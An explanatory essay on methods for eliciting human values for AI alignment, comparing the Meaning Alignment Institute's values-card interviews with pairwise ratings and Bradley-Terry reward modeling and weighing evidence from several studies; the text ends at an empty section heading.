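# Eliciting values by asking what people attend to when making meaningful choices

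## What it means to elicit a value

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and writing it down in a form that someone else can use. Psychologists do it with questionnaires, market researchers with interviews, and pollsters with surveys. Developers of AI language models now do it too, because chatbots have to answer contested questions and developers want those answers to rest on more than their own opinions. They usually show people two answers and ask which is better.

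In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed eliciting values by interviewing people about a choice that mattered to them and recording what they paid attention to while making it. The proposal came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, with support from OpenAI. The trial had 500 participants, matched to the United States population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a girl who says she is Christian and considering an abortion asks what she should do.

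### One question, four records

Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot should reply to a woman deciding whether to have an abortion. One way to find out is a pairwise rating, a judgement of which of two options is better. The developer writes one reply that recommends keeping the baby and another that recommends an abortion, and a member of the public picks one. The record shows only which reply the person picked, not whether they were thinking of scripture or of a sister's experience, or just found the other reply rude.

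If the developer asks an open question instead, people often answer with a slogan. Some participants in the 2024 trial began with lines like "Abortion is murder". A slogan roughly shows which side a person is on, but it gives a chatbot little help in deciding what to write to a frightened girl. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a slogan may signal group membership or summarize a position someone has thought through, and that you can't tell which from the words alone.

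A third kind of record is the one-word value, such as "freedom" or "tradition". Researchers like these because they are easy to count. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with a language model, used a prompt that asked for a label of one to four words for each value a user expressed. But people use the same word for different things. "Honesty" can mean matching one's claims to the evidence, choosing words that the listener won't misread, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself even when it is hard. Klingefjord and colleagues treat these as three separate values.

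Their own format is a list of things to attend to. Two criteria from the trial are whether the reply helps the girl find more experienced people in her life and whether it encourages her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda on her.

| Form of record | From one side | From the other side | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | The reply that recommends keeping the baby wins | The reply that recommends an abortion wins | The reason |
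| Slogan | "Abortion is murder" | "Pro-choice" | How to treat the person asking |
| One-word value | Tradition, authority | Freedom, agency | What the speaker means by the word |
| Things to attend to | Whether she can find someone with more life experience to consult | Whether she makes her own choice, free of anyone's agenda | A verdict on abortion |

The two entries in the bottom row are compatible, since a single reply could point the girl to a trusted aunt and also leave the decision to her. This compatibility is much of the format's appeal. But if a participant believes abortion is murder, the record leaves that belief out. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that the interview has identified the value underlying the ideology. A sceptic could reply that the format produces agreement by omitting what people disagree about.

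### Preferences, goals, norms and values

A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. A goal is more concrete. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an end state that someone pursues within a particular task, in the service of one or more values. It is often impossible to infer the value from the goal. For example, a student who wants to finish college may care about independence, or about not letting her parents down. A norm is a rule or expectation that a group shares and that guides behaviour, such as keeping promises. A person can follow a norm without caring about it.

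"Value" is the hard term to define because at least two serious definitions are in use. Hegemann and colleagues take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, for whom a value is an abstract guiding principle that holds across situations and that each person ranks as more or less important than other principles. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Values in this second sense are tied to kinds of situations, so the same person might have one value for advising someone in distress and another for disciplining a child. A questionnaire built on the first definition and an interview built on the second could therefore give different results for the same person without either being wrong.

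Most of the technical literature does not choose between them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, but they would have to be far too high for the field to count as careful about values. The researchers built their sample by following citations from four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it was likely to lean towards preferences. The annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modest for a question like that.

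Hegemann and colleagues give an example of why the difference matters. An assistant program handles someone's email and has a full record of the owner's past choices. The owner values consistency and has always refused requests for more time, so when a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the program politely refuses. The owner would have said yes, because this time care for the student outweighed consistency.

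Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate Taylor's phrase "not merely instrumental" with the choice of a restaurant for reconnecting with a dear friend. You check whether the restaurant is open, and you also consider whether it allows the intimacy you want with your friend. Both are attentional policies, meaning criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice. Being open is only a means to getting dinner, so checking for it doesn't show what you cherish. Attending to intimacy is a constitutive attentional policy, because you think doing so is part of being a good friend and living well. A meaningful choice is one in which constitutive policies play a major role, so that some options seem higher or lower, not just more or less useful. On this account, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

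The 2024 paper acknowledges in a footnote that the line between the two sorts of criteria is not sharp, and doesn't try to defend it. A quiet room might matter to one diner for intimacy and to another because of poor hearing. The wording of a criterion therefore doesn't settle which sort it is. Only the person can say, so the method relies on self-report to tell the two apart.

### How judgements become training data

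The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the standard process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People compare answers because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This discards a lot of information. In early work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred. This process is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models often do the rating instead of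 people.

A developer might want something other than a ranking because rankings are hard to learn from. People might prefer answer A because it is longer, more specific or more confident, and the ranking is consistent with all three explanations. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) therefore asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their criteria as well as their rankings in *CoVal*, an OpenAI project. Participants ranked four answers to a question, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, and could add their own. OpenAI showed them particular prompts and responses rather than its whole Model Spec (the public document on how its models should behave) to get detailed reasoning about specific cases.

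There are deeper objections too. Edelman and colleagues argue that choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as values, and that a ranking cannot separate them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind pairwise comparisons: that people can always decide between the two options, and that their judgements about single cases are enough to reveal what rule they want. But someone who wants a rule to treat groups in proportion can't judge one case without knowing what the rule does in the others. The paper examines when pairwise comparisons can faithfully reflect what people think, rather than rejecting the method.

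### Four tests

Reliability is the degree to which a method gives the same result when repeated or when another person applies it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compared people's questionnaire answers with their choices in realistic scenarios, checked this by repeating five scenarios with the options in a new order. Repeating a scenario within one sitting catches careless answering but misses answers that change over a month. Interviews have a further problem because two interviewers might write up the same conversation differently.

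Predictive validity is the degree to which an elicited value predicts choices that were not used to elicit it. Hitzig and colleagues tested this by asking 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the original questions. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is real but modest, and the test somewhat favored the criteria because the researchers had produced some of the new answers by rewriting old ones to meet more of them. The test also used pooled criteria to predict the choices of typical raters. The 2024 interview method needs evidence that is harder to get, that what one person reports attending to predicts what that same person does later.

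The next test is whether the answer is free of interviewer effects, which are changes caused by the interviewer's wording, follow-up questions, summaries or identity. The risk is greatest for what psychologists call constructed preferences, which people form while answering instead of holding beforehand. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long exchange with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have reported unprompted from what the system suggested and they accepted. Forms can also influence answers. Hitzig and colleagues note that their ready-made criteria may have anchored what participants said next.

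The last test is how easily many people's answers can be combined. A chatbot that serves a whole population needs some joint result, and votes are much easier to add up than paragraphs. Hitzig and colleagues released their data in two versions. The full version averages about 15 criteria per question, and some of them conflict. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion is for the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is for it to include the Islamic context. The short version keeps at most four compatible criteria per question, which makes it far easier to use, but it often reflects whichever views were dominant among the participants.

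### Endorsement and accuracy

In the 2024 trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. This is good evidence that people accepted it, which matters if the results will shape a system that affects them. It is much weaker evidence that the results were correct. For example, a chatbot could interview people and then give them all the same values card about listening with compassion. (A values card is a short written record of one value, with a title, a summary and a list of constitutive attentional policies.) This method would be perfectly reliable, and its results would be trivially easy to combine. Most participants would probably say that the card captured something they cared about, even though the method had found out nothing about any of them.

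One published transcript from the trial shows how a participant can come to endorse a card. A participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in false religions. The chatbot answered that the card would not guide its dealings with all users, which was odd because the study was meant to build a shared target for training. The participant refused again. The chatbot then narrowed the question to the participant's own conversations, and the participant agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The transcript ends there, with the card unchanged. A survey could count this person as satisfied even though the card lacks the condition they insisted on.

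Researchers who measure perceptions usually acknowledge that those perceptions may be wrong. Hegemann and colleagues built their scale from the ratings of 607 people and checked it on another 259. They call what it measures *perceived* value alignment, because users see only a system's behavior, not its internal objectives. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people judged how well a language model had picked up their values from casual chats. The study's interview guide gives the example of a participant who says they would never have used the model's words but believe exactly what those words express. Such a remark might reflect a real discovery or ordinary politeness towards a fluent summary. Telling which requires other evidence, such as what the person chooses next.

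### Four views of elicitation

There are four main views of how to elicit values. The first, which the 2024 trial was based on, is that a value is something a person attends to in a meaningful choice and regards as part of living well, so it can be elicited by asking about the choice. The second is that values show up in the pattern of what people pick when they compare options, whether or not they can explain it. The third, the interpretive view, is that values are embedded in stories and situations and someone has to interpret them. For example, *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) infers a person's moral outlook from their decisions in a role-playing game and records it as a narrative profile. The fourth, held by advocates of informed discussion, is that the answers worth having are those people give after learning about an issue and debating it with others.

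## Values as what a person attends to

On the attentional view, two people can make the same choice but act on different values, because they attend to different things. Suppose each tells a friend that her business is failing. One attends to whether the evidence justifies such a harsh verdict, and the other to whether the friend will hear more criticism than intended. A record of their choices would show no difference, and neither would a questionnaire that asked whether they value honesty.

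Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea from theories of sequential choice, in which a person makes a decision through a series of smaller ones, each keeping some options and dropping others. Each small decision needs a criterion, so what a person attends to while choosing is a clue to their criteria. It is also easier to judge a chatbot by a list of such criteria than by a word like "freedom".

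They also argue that this kind of record is hard to fake, because someone who has only heard a rousing speech about a value does not know what people who regularly live by it notice. A political campaign could get many people to repeat a slogan, but would have more trouble getting them to describe a way of paying attention they had never practised.

### Taylor, Chang and Velleman

The philosopher Charles Taylor introduced the term "strong evaluation" in the 1970s, and Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces how he used it afterwards. Taylor starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires, and adds that people can judge their desires in two ways. If you pick vanilla ice cream over strawberry because you feel like it, you are evaluating weakly. If you drop the ice cream to save a drowning child, you are evaluating strongly, because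 you regard one desire as worthier than the other. If you stopped caring whether people drowned, you couldn't dismiss that as a change in taste, as you could if you stopped liking vanilla.

The 2024 definition of a meaningful choice uses Taylor's vocabulary, including the contrasts between higher and lower, virtuous and vicious, noble and base. But the phrase "not merely instrumental", which Klingefjord and colleagues present as Taylor's definition of a value, doesn't make quite the same distinction. A taste for vanilla ice cream isn't instrumental, yet it is a standard example of a weak evaluation. Tastes are excluded by the further condition that the person regards attending to the criterion as part of living well.

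The second difference matters more. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor held that the validity of strong evaluations does not depend on our desires or choices, and that they give us standards for judging our desires. A person can therefore be wrong about what is worthy. An interview can record only what the person regards as worthy, which on Taylor's view may be mistaken. Klingefjord and colleagues leave sorting better values from worse ones to a later step, in which participants judge which of two values is wiser.

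In *All Things Considered*, Ruth Chang (2004) asks how anyone can weigh considerations as unlike as cost and taste. A philosophy department choosing between two job candidates may have to weigh one's originality against the other's sense of history. It can compare them because both are parts of philosophical talent, and an understanding of philosophical talent settles how much each should count. Chang proposes that most such judgements rest on a "more comprehensive value" of this kind, even when the value has no name. Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* describes the values that combine moral concerns with self-interest as typically nameless. Okapal's *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes Chang's case, so the method relies on a contested theory here. Still, if some values have no name, that is a good reason to record them by listing their parts.

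Chang also separates the question of which things should matter in a situation from the question of how much each of them counts. We might call a colleague insensitive for failing to see that a discussion with a student should serve the student's needs as well as the colleague's own enjoyment. Seeing those needs but giving them too little weight is a different mistake. Chang's distinction is probably the best philosophical support for recording what people attend to, since some moral failures are failures to notice. A list of things to attend to can prevent the first mistake, but it offers little help with the second because it has no weights.

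The third source is David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (2007, first published in 1989), which argues that we decide what to do by working out what would make sense to us. A review of his later book *How We Get Along* describes the idea through an improvising actor who plays herself and does whatever makes sense given her own wants and convictions. If Velleman is right, people already have a working account of why they act as they do, and an interviewer can ask for it. Klingefjord and colleagues cite *Practical Reflection* without saying what they take from it, but this seems to be the idea most useful to them.

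Velleman's theory also creates a difficulty for interviews, because it holds that people often make their beliefs about themselves true by acting on them. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review in *The Philosophical Review*, considers a diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad", which is both an order and a prediction. The reviewer objects that a belief which brings about its own truth isn't knowledge, because knowledge has to fit facts that already exist. Similarly, a father who tells an interviewer "I pay attention to whether my son is curious" may be describing what he did last week or resolving to do better. A developer might welcome either, but only a description is evidence about the choice the father made.

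### From attention to a value

One of the trial's scenarios shows how the definitions build on each other. A parent writes that their ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. A mother deciding what to do in this position might consider how late it is, whether the school will punish him, and whether anything makes his eyes light up, all of which are attentional policies.

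The time and the threat of punishment matter to her only because they affect what will work. Looking for signs of interest, however, may be a constitutive attentional policy. It is one if she thinks that noticing what excites her son is part of being a good parent and would keep doing it even if the homework were finished, but not if she does it only because interested children get better marks.

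One card from the trial, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide a person towards their passions. The mother's choice is meaningful if considerations like these play a major role in it. If she is just trying to get a worksheet into a schoolbag before the bus comes, it is an ordinary practical choice, even though the child and the homework are the same.

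Treating a value as a set of constitutive policies gives a precise test of whether two people share one. They do if they would attend to the same things. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore give each of the three senses of "honesty" its own card. The last column below is an illustration using the earlier example of the friend with the failing business.

| Card | What the person attends to | What the person might tell the friend |
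|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about the claim, the line between fact and speculation, evidence against their view | Which figures look bad, and how sure they are |
| Honest Exchange | Words she can't misread, details that give the full picture, openings for her to share what she knows | A careful account of the problem, followed by a question about how she sees it |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether the words feel true in the body, chances to speak from the heart when it is risky | That they have felt uneasy about the business for months |

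These lead people to act differently and can conflict. The person with the third card might speak up on a strong gut feeling, while the person with the first would want to see the accounts. A developer who trained a chatbot to be "honest" would therefore have to choose between them, knowingly or not. The third card also suits a chatbot poorly, because a chatbot has no body in which words could feel true. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person in a given situation may not be the best ones for a language model.

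In a talk about the method, Klingefjord and colleagues tell the audience to ignore a card's title and summary, which the software generates, and to look at the list. But lists can overlap, as in the first two honesty cards, which both include acknowledging the limits of one's own knowledge. Whether two overlapping cards count as the same value is a practical decision, which a language model made in the trial.

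### The interview, step by step

The participant first picked a scenario. The scenarios were the questions about abortion and homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider when responding.

This is a slightly strange place to begin. The definition is about choices that people make in their own lives, and few participants can ever have had to decide how a chatbot should answer a stranger. The interviewer therefore had to steer the conversation from ChatGPT's choice to one of the participant's own. Its instructions gave it four strategies:

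- Similar choices. The chatbot usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be describing.
- The good beneath a rule. If the participant offered a rule or slogan, such as "children need discipline", the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible, and what they attend to in deciding that it is right.
- Personal history. A participant who couldn't answer in general terms might remember an occasion when they lived by the value, and what they noticed then.
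- Role models. If no story came to mind, the chatbot could ask about someone they admire for having the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

Once the chatbot had a set of criteria, its instructions were to check that they were constitutive for the participant and not merely useful. A separate prompt then turned them into a card. The chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, and the participant could request changes until satisfied.

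Five hundred people will describe many of the same things in different words, but the later steps needed a single card for each value, so the software merged cards that expressed the same one. It kept a pool of accepted cards, which was empty at the start. When a participant finished the conversation, the software drafted a card for them. Before showing it, the software searched the pool for cards with similar criteria, ignoring titles and summaries. GPT-4 then judged whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw that card instead of their own and said how well it represented what they cared about. If none did, the new card joined the pool.

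The written standard for a match was strict. People following either card had to attend to exactly the same things, and one card's author had to feel that the other card fully captured what they cared about. The cards also needed about the same level of detail, and both authors would have to consider any remaining difference an oversight. But GPT-4 made the comparison before asking the participant, so it had to predict how the authors would feel.

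The trial ended with 85 cards, or one for about every six participants. Some of this reduction must reflect real agreement. The procedure also gave early participants more influence over the wording than late ones, who were more likely to find a suitable card already in the pool.

### What participants reported

The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the process, including the later steps in which they judged other people's values. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a values card, and 95% felt that their card after merging represented them well.

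Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether people with strong ideological commitments felt misrepresented by the interview. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first answer was, for instance by whether it echoed political slogans or made strong judgements about other people's lives. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological, and compared the groups on a survey question about whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation between how ideological participants' first answers were and how well they felt these values represented them.

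They also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a website where people vote on short statements written by others. The interview process scored higher on every relevant survey question. Participants also said they came out with a better idea of what was important to them.

These are good results for a 15-minute conversation with a 2024 chatbot. They show that ordinary people could do the task and that most didn't resent it, neither of which was obvious in advance. But each figure is weaker evidence about values than it looks. The chatbot had instructions to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a card, so the 97% measures how often people cooperated long enough for it to do so. The 95% shows only that people found the merged card acceptable.

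The lack of a correlation with ideology is reassuring about fairness, since a process that alienated religious conservatives or committed activists would probably have produced one. But participants overwhelmingly agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, which left little variation for ideology to explain. The survey question covered both the values people submitted and those they voted for, so it can't isolate their reaction to the card. The interview may have helped people see what they already valued, or they may have worked out a position during the conversation. Either explanation fits their feeling of greater clarity equally well.

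Another result was meant to show that the cards apply beyond the scenario that produced them. Each participant saw a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and selected those that would be wise to use in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that the values generalize. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to be about anything in particular. The format may be less fine-grained than it appears if cards about advising a pregnant teenager fit a question about rioters' weapons as well as the cards written for that question. The software also chose which cards to show by how similar they were in theme to the participant's own value, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

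### Thick models of value

In 2025 Edelman and colleagues made the method part of a larger argument about "thick models of value". A thick model is a structured way of representing values that takes a position on what values are and how they relate to one another, but leaves open which ones people should hold. The term is an analogy with philosophy, where a concept like "courageous" is called thick because it describes a person as well as praising them, whereas "good" is thin. They contrast thick models with two thinner approaches.

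One approach is to represent what people care about as preferences, but these mix values with impulse and social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by setting aside choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to set aside requires some view of what is good for people. They make a similar point about designing questions. To find out whether someone has integrity, a researcher would ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, but would need to know what integrity is to choose those questions.

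This argument refutes the view that preferences are a neutral measure, but it doesn't show that attentional policies are the right alternative. A researcher could also use other theories of value to decide which comparisons to ask for.

The other thin approach is to write values down as plain text, as developers do when they instruct a model to "be helpful". If a student asks such a model for the answers to a take-home exam, it might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, and each could count as helpful. Edelman and colleagues conclude that text without further structure is an unreliable basis for reasoning about values. But a values card is also text that a model has to interpret, and a phrase like "Opportunities to speak from the heart" can be read in many ways. The card improves on plain text because it is more detailed and everything on it is supposed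 to be of one kind, but the difference is one of degree.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* compares the structure in a thick model to grammar, which shapes sentences without dictating what people say. The values card is more restrictive than this comparison suggests, because it has no room for prohibitions. "Never kill an innocent person" is a grammatical English sentence, but the interview treats a sentence like that as a rule and asks what good it serves. The wider programme does have room for prohibitions, since Edelman and colleagues discuss norms as well as values, and some of the thick models they describe are about which rules people could justify to each other.

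Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in their comparison table as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. This is more accurate than their claim that emerging research demonstrates the models' viability, because their main example of eliciting values is the 2024 trial. On this point, the 2025 paper adds an argument but no new test. The institute's example of an assistant that understands "health" as the joy of physical activity, and not just a longer life, is hypothetical. Edelman and colleagues also list as an open question whether values elicited as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

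OpenAI's CoVal project uses part of this idea without the philosophy. It also collects people's criteria, but it doesn't interview them to separate what they cherish from what they find useful. Some of its criteria, such as the one against unrequested religious commentary, are what Klingefjord and colleagues would call rules.

### Does attention mark value?

The method depends on attention being a reasonable guide to what people value. Attention can fail as a guide in two ways, even if people accurately remember what they attended to. The accuracy of their memory is a separate problem with its own evidence.

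People attend to many things that they don't value. In the trial's published transcript, for example, the participant recalls attending to how scared she was. Price, embarrassment and a ringing phone can also dominate a decision. The check for constitutive policies is meant to remove such things, and it may well do so. But then the person's attention supplies only the candidates and the detail, and the check identifies the value, based on what the person regards as part of living well.

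The opposite failure is harder to fix. Some values keep certain options from coming to mind at all. A thoroughly honest woman filling in her tax return doesn't consider hiding income. If you asked her what she paid attention to, she would probably mention the arithmetic and the deadline. Her honesty explains what she did, but nothing she attended to would reveal it. Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that the interviewer should ask about a different choice, one where she had to think about honesty. That would often work, but it means the method is best at finding values people still struggle with and may miss the ones they hold most securely.

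The claim that attentional policies are hard to fake also depends on participants describing values they have lived by, which the fourth questioning strategy doesn't require. Someone who can't think of an occasion when they lived by a value may describe what an admired person would notice, which they could have learned from a film. GPT-4 wrote the cards fluently without having lived by any of the values on them. Inventing a list of criteria is probably still harder than repeating a slogan, but a plausible, detailed list doesn't prove that the participant has lived by the value.

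So attention is a rich source of detail about a value that someone has, and rather weak evidence that they have it.

### Do slogans conceal a less divisive value?

Klingefjord and colleagues think that most conflicts over values are illusory, because one or both sides have offered something that isn't a value. They call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another. They suggest that such a statement may have a personal value behind it that others would find easy to respect. One person might insist that companies should have no bosses because they care about hearing from people without power, and another because they think large hierarchies are inefficient. Either could explain their position to an opponent much better by giving that reason than by repeating the slogan.

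This does happen, and a method that brings it out is worth having. But according to the paper's appendix, people can also adopt an ideology because of peer pressure or because they enjoy having a shared cause. Edelman and colleagues also note that some preferences have no value behind them, and say that the interview filters these out. If so, some interviews should end with nothing to record, yet only 3% of participants failed to reach a card, for whatever reason. Perhaps nearly everyone who repeated a slogan also had a relevant value, or perhaps a persistent interviewer can get almost anyone to give an answer that looks like a value.

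Slogans that express a moral belief pose a deeper problem. A woman who says that abortion is murder may be taking a side in politics. She may also mean that a child's life has a claim on us whatever we want, which is very close to Taylor's description of a strong evaluation. In that case there is no need to look for a value behind the slogan. Asking her what good a rule against abortion protects won't make her answer less divisive either, because she will say that it protects the child.

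An interviewer could test whether a card captures what was behind a slogan. Suppose the participant's card is about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The interviewer could describe a case in which the chatbot does that, the girl talks to a wise aunt, and she then has the abortion. If the participant is content with the chatbot's reply, the card probably captures what she wanted from the chatbot. If she still thinks the chatbot helped bring about a killing, the card describes something else she cares about, and her original objection stands. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report asking anyone a question like this.

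## Values as what comparisons reveal

One way to check a values card is to show the participant two replies that both fit it and ask which is better. Suppose both replies send the pregnant girl to a wise aunt, and one also explains where to get an abortion. If the participant prefers one, the card leaves out something she cares about. Someone who takes the comparative view might also question why the card is needed, since the developer wants to predict the participant's choice between replies.

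### The case for comparisons

In a pairwise rating, the rater compares two concrete replies and doesn't need a word for what makes one better. Someone who has never thought about "compassion" as a value can still tell which reply sounds as if its writer had listened. The rater also has no interviewer to please and no fluent summary to accept out of politeness.

Comparisons are also quick. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied how people would allocate scarce kidneys. Participants made 60 choices between patients in each session, while the 2024 interview process took the typical participant 15 minutes to produce one card.

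People seem to be a little better at comparing things than at scoring them one at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements of images both ways. When annotators gave single scores, one used the extremes of the scale 10% of the time and another 81%, a difference that reflects their habits more than the images. Comparisons avoid this problem, and they brought each annotator's ranking closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. The gain is modest, and moral judgements may not behave like aesthetic ones.

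Comparisons can also correct a developer's assumptions, such as the assumption that people want a chatbot that remembers them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of replies to their own past questions. The model had been given facts about the person before writing one reply but not the other. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised reply 38.7% of the time and the impersonal one 41.9%, with the rest ties. When the model was instructed to use personal facts wherever possible, the impersonal reply won by 49.3% to 34.6%. Asking people in an interview whether they like to feel understood might well have suggested more support for personalisation.

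Finally, comparisons yield a number, and training needs a number to increase.

### From choices to a score

The usual way to get that number is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

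If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If people choose A 75% of the time, then 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) must equal 1/0.75, or 4/3, so the exponential is 1/3. The score difference is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A 90% win rate gives a difference of the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.1 therefore doesn't measure an amount of goodness. The model could also be wrong about how comparisons combine. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two score differences add up to 2.2, so A should beat C 90% of the time. People's choices may not fit this prediction, especially if A and B differ in warmth while B and C differ in accuracy.

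Developers use the formula to train the reward model:

1. A rater chooses one of two answers to a question.
2. The reward model, typically a language model altered to output a number instead of text, scores both answers. Say it gives 0.2 to the answer the rater chose and 0.5 to the other.
3. The formula turns this into a probability of 43% for the choice the rater actually made.
4. Training adjusts the reward model to make that probability higher, which means raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.
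5. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

Developers rarely observe a win rate like 75% for any one pair. In two well-known public datasets, Anthropic's HH and the more international PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. The reward model has to estimate the rate from choices between similar answers.

Even a correct finding that A is chosen 75% of the time is ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that if one person picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But the same figure could come from someone who has no view, or whose choice depends on which answer appeared first. It could also come from a population in which three-quarters firmly favor A and the rest firmly oppose it, which raises the separate problem of how to combine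 people's answers.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose two raters both prefer the reply that tells a girl considering an abortion to talk to her pastor. One expects the pastor to talk her out of it, and the other expects the pastor to help her accept whatever she decides. The raters want different things from the conversation, but their data are identical, and the reward model will give higher scores to replies that mention pastors.

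For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Most participants thought that years on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some took a long wait to mean that the patient needed a kidney urgently, some considered how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it was only fair to serve people in order. All three groups would favour the patient who had waited longer. They could disagree, however, about whether to choose a man who has waited six years but is doing well or a woman who joined the list last month and is deteriorating fast.

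Participants were similarly divided over drinking and smoking. Some wanted to know whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others thought patients should answer for their past behavior. A reformed drinker would therefore get higher priority from the first group than from the second.

Edelman and colleagues make this objection more generally. A ranking doesn't include reasons, so it can't represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after their health in order to be there for their children. It also doesn't separate values from other influences on choice. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to family pressure, and the ranking is the same either way.

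This second complaint is strongest against data on what people click, buy or watch. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's question isn't addicted to either and has little reason to choose on impulse. But raters also prefer answers for reasons that have little to do with values, such as length or layout. The criteria that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used to predict people's choices included form, such as how many headings a reply had, as well as substance.

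### Recovering reasons from choices

A defender of comparisons can reply that we can infer a rater's reasons from many choices, even if we can't from one. In the kidney study with repeated sessions, Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including child dependents, years of life gained and years on the waiting list. They then used a Bradley-Terry model in which each patient's score is a weighted sum of these features, and estimated the weights from a participant's choices.

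Suppose a participant's choices imply a weight of 0.5 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year. Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven. A is ahead by 1.5 on dependents and behind by 1.2 on waiting, a net difference of 0.3, so the model predicts that this participant will choose A 57% of the time. The weights give the participant's trade-off between dependents and waiting without anyone having to ask for it, and the participant might not have been able to state it. A values card has no weights, so it doesn't provide this trade-off.

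The weights show how much waiting counts but not whether it counts as urgency or as fairness. To learn which, a researcher would have to add a comparison in which urgency and fairness favor different patients, like the one between the stable man and the deteriorating woman. The form of the model can also be wrong. Half of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A fixed weight per child would misdescribe that rule. More comparisons could reveal this too, but only if someone thought to look for it.

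Chatbot answers don't come with a list of features, so researchers have tried to extract one from the data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read batches of ten comparisons along with the participants' choices and proposed criteria that would explain them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 12 criteria and estimated a weight for each. The weighted criteria correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose data had not been used to produce them. A language model that simply judged which reply the user would prefer was correct 59.6% of the time.

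That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the criteria were the participants' own reasons. According to *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), different language models find different principles in the same comparisons and can interpret the same principle differently. If several explanations fit the choices about equally well, a developer can't tell from the choices which one the raters had in mind.

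### Choosing what to compare

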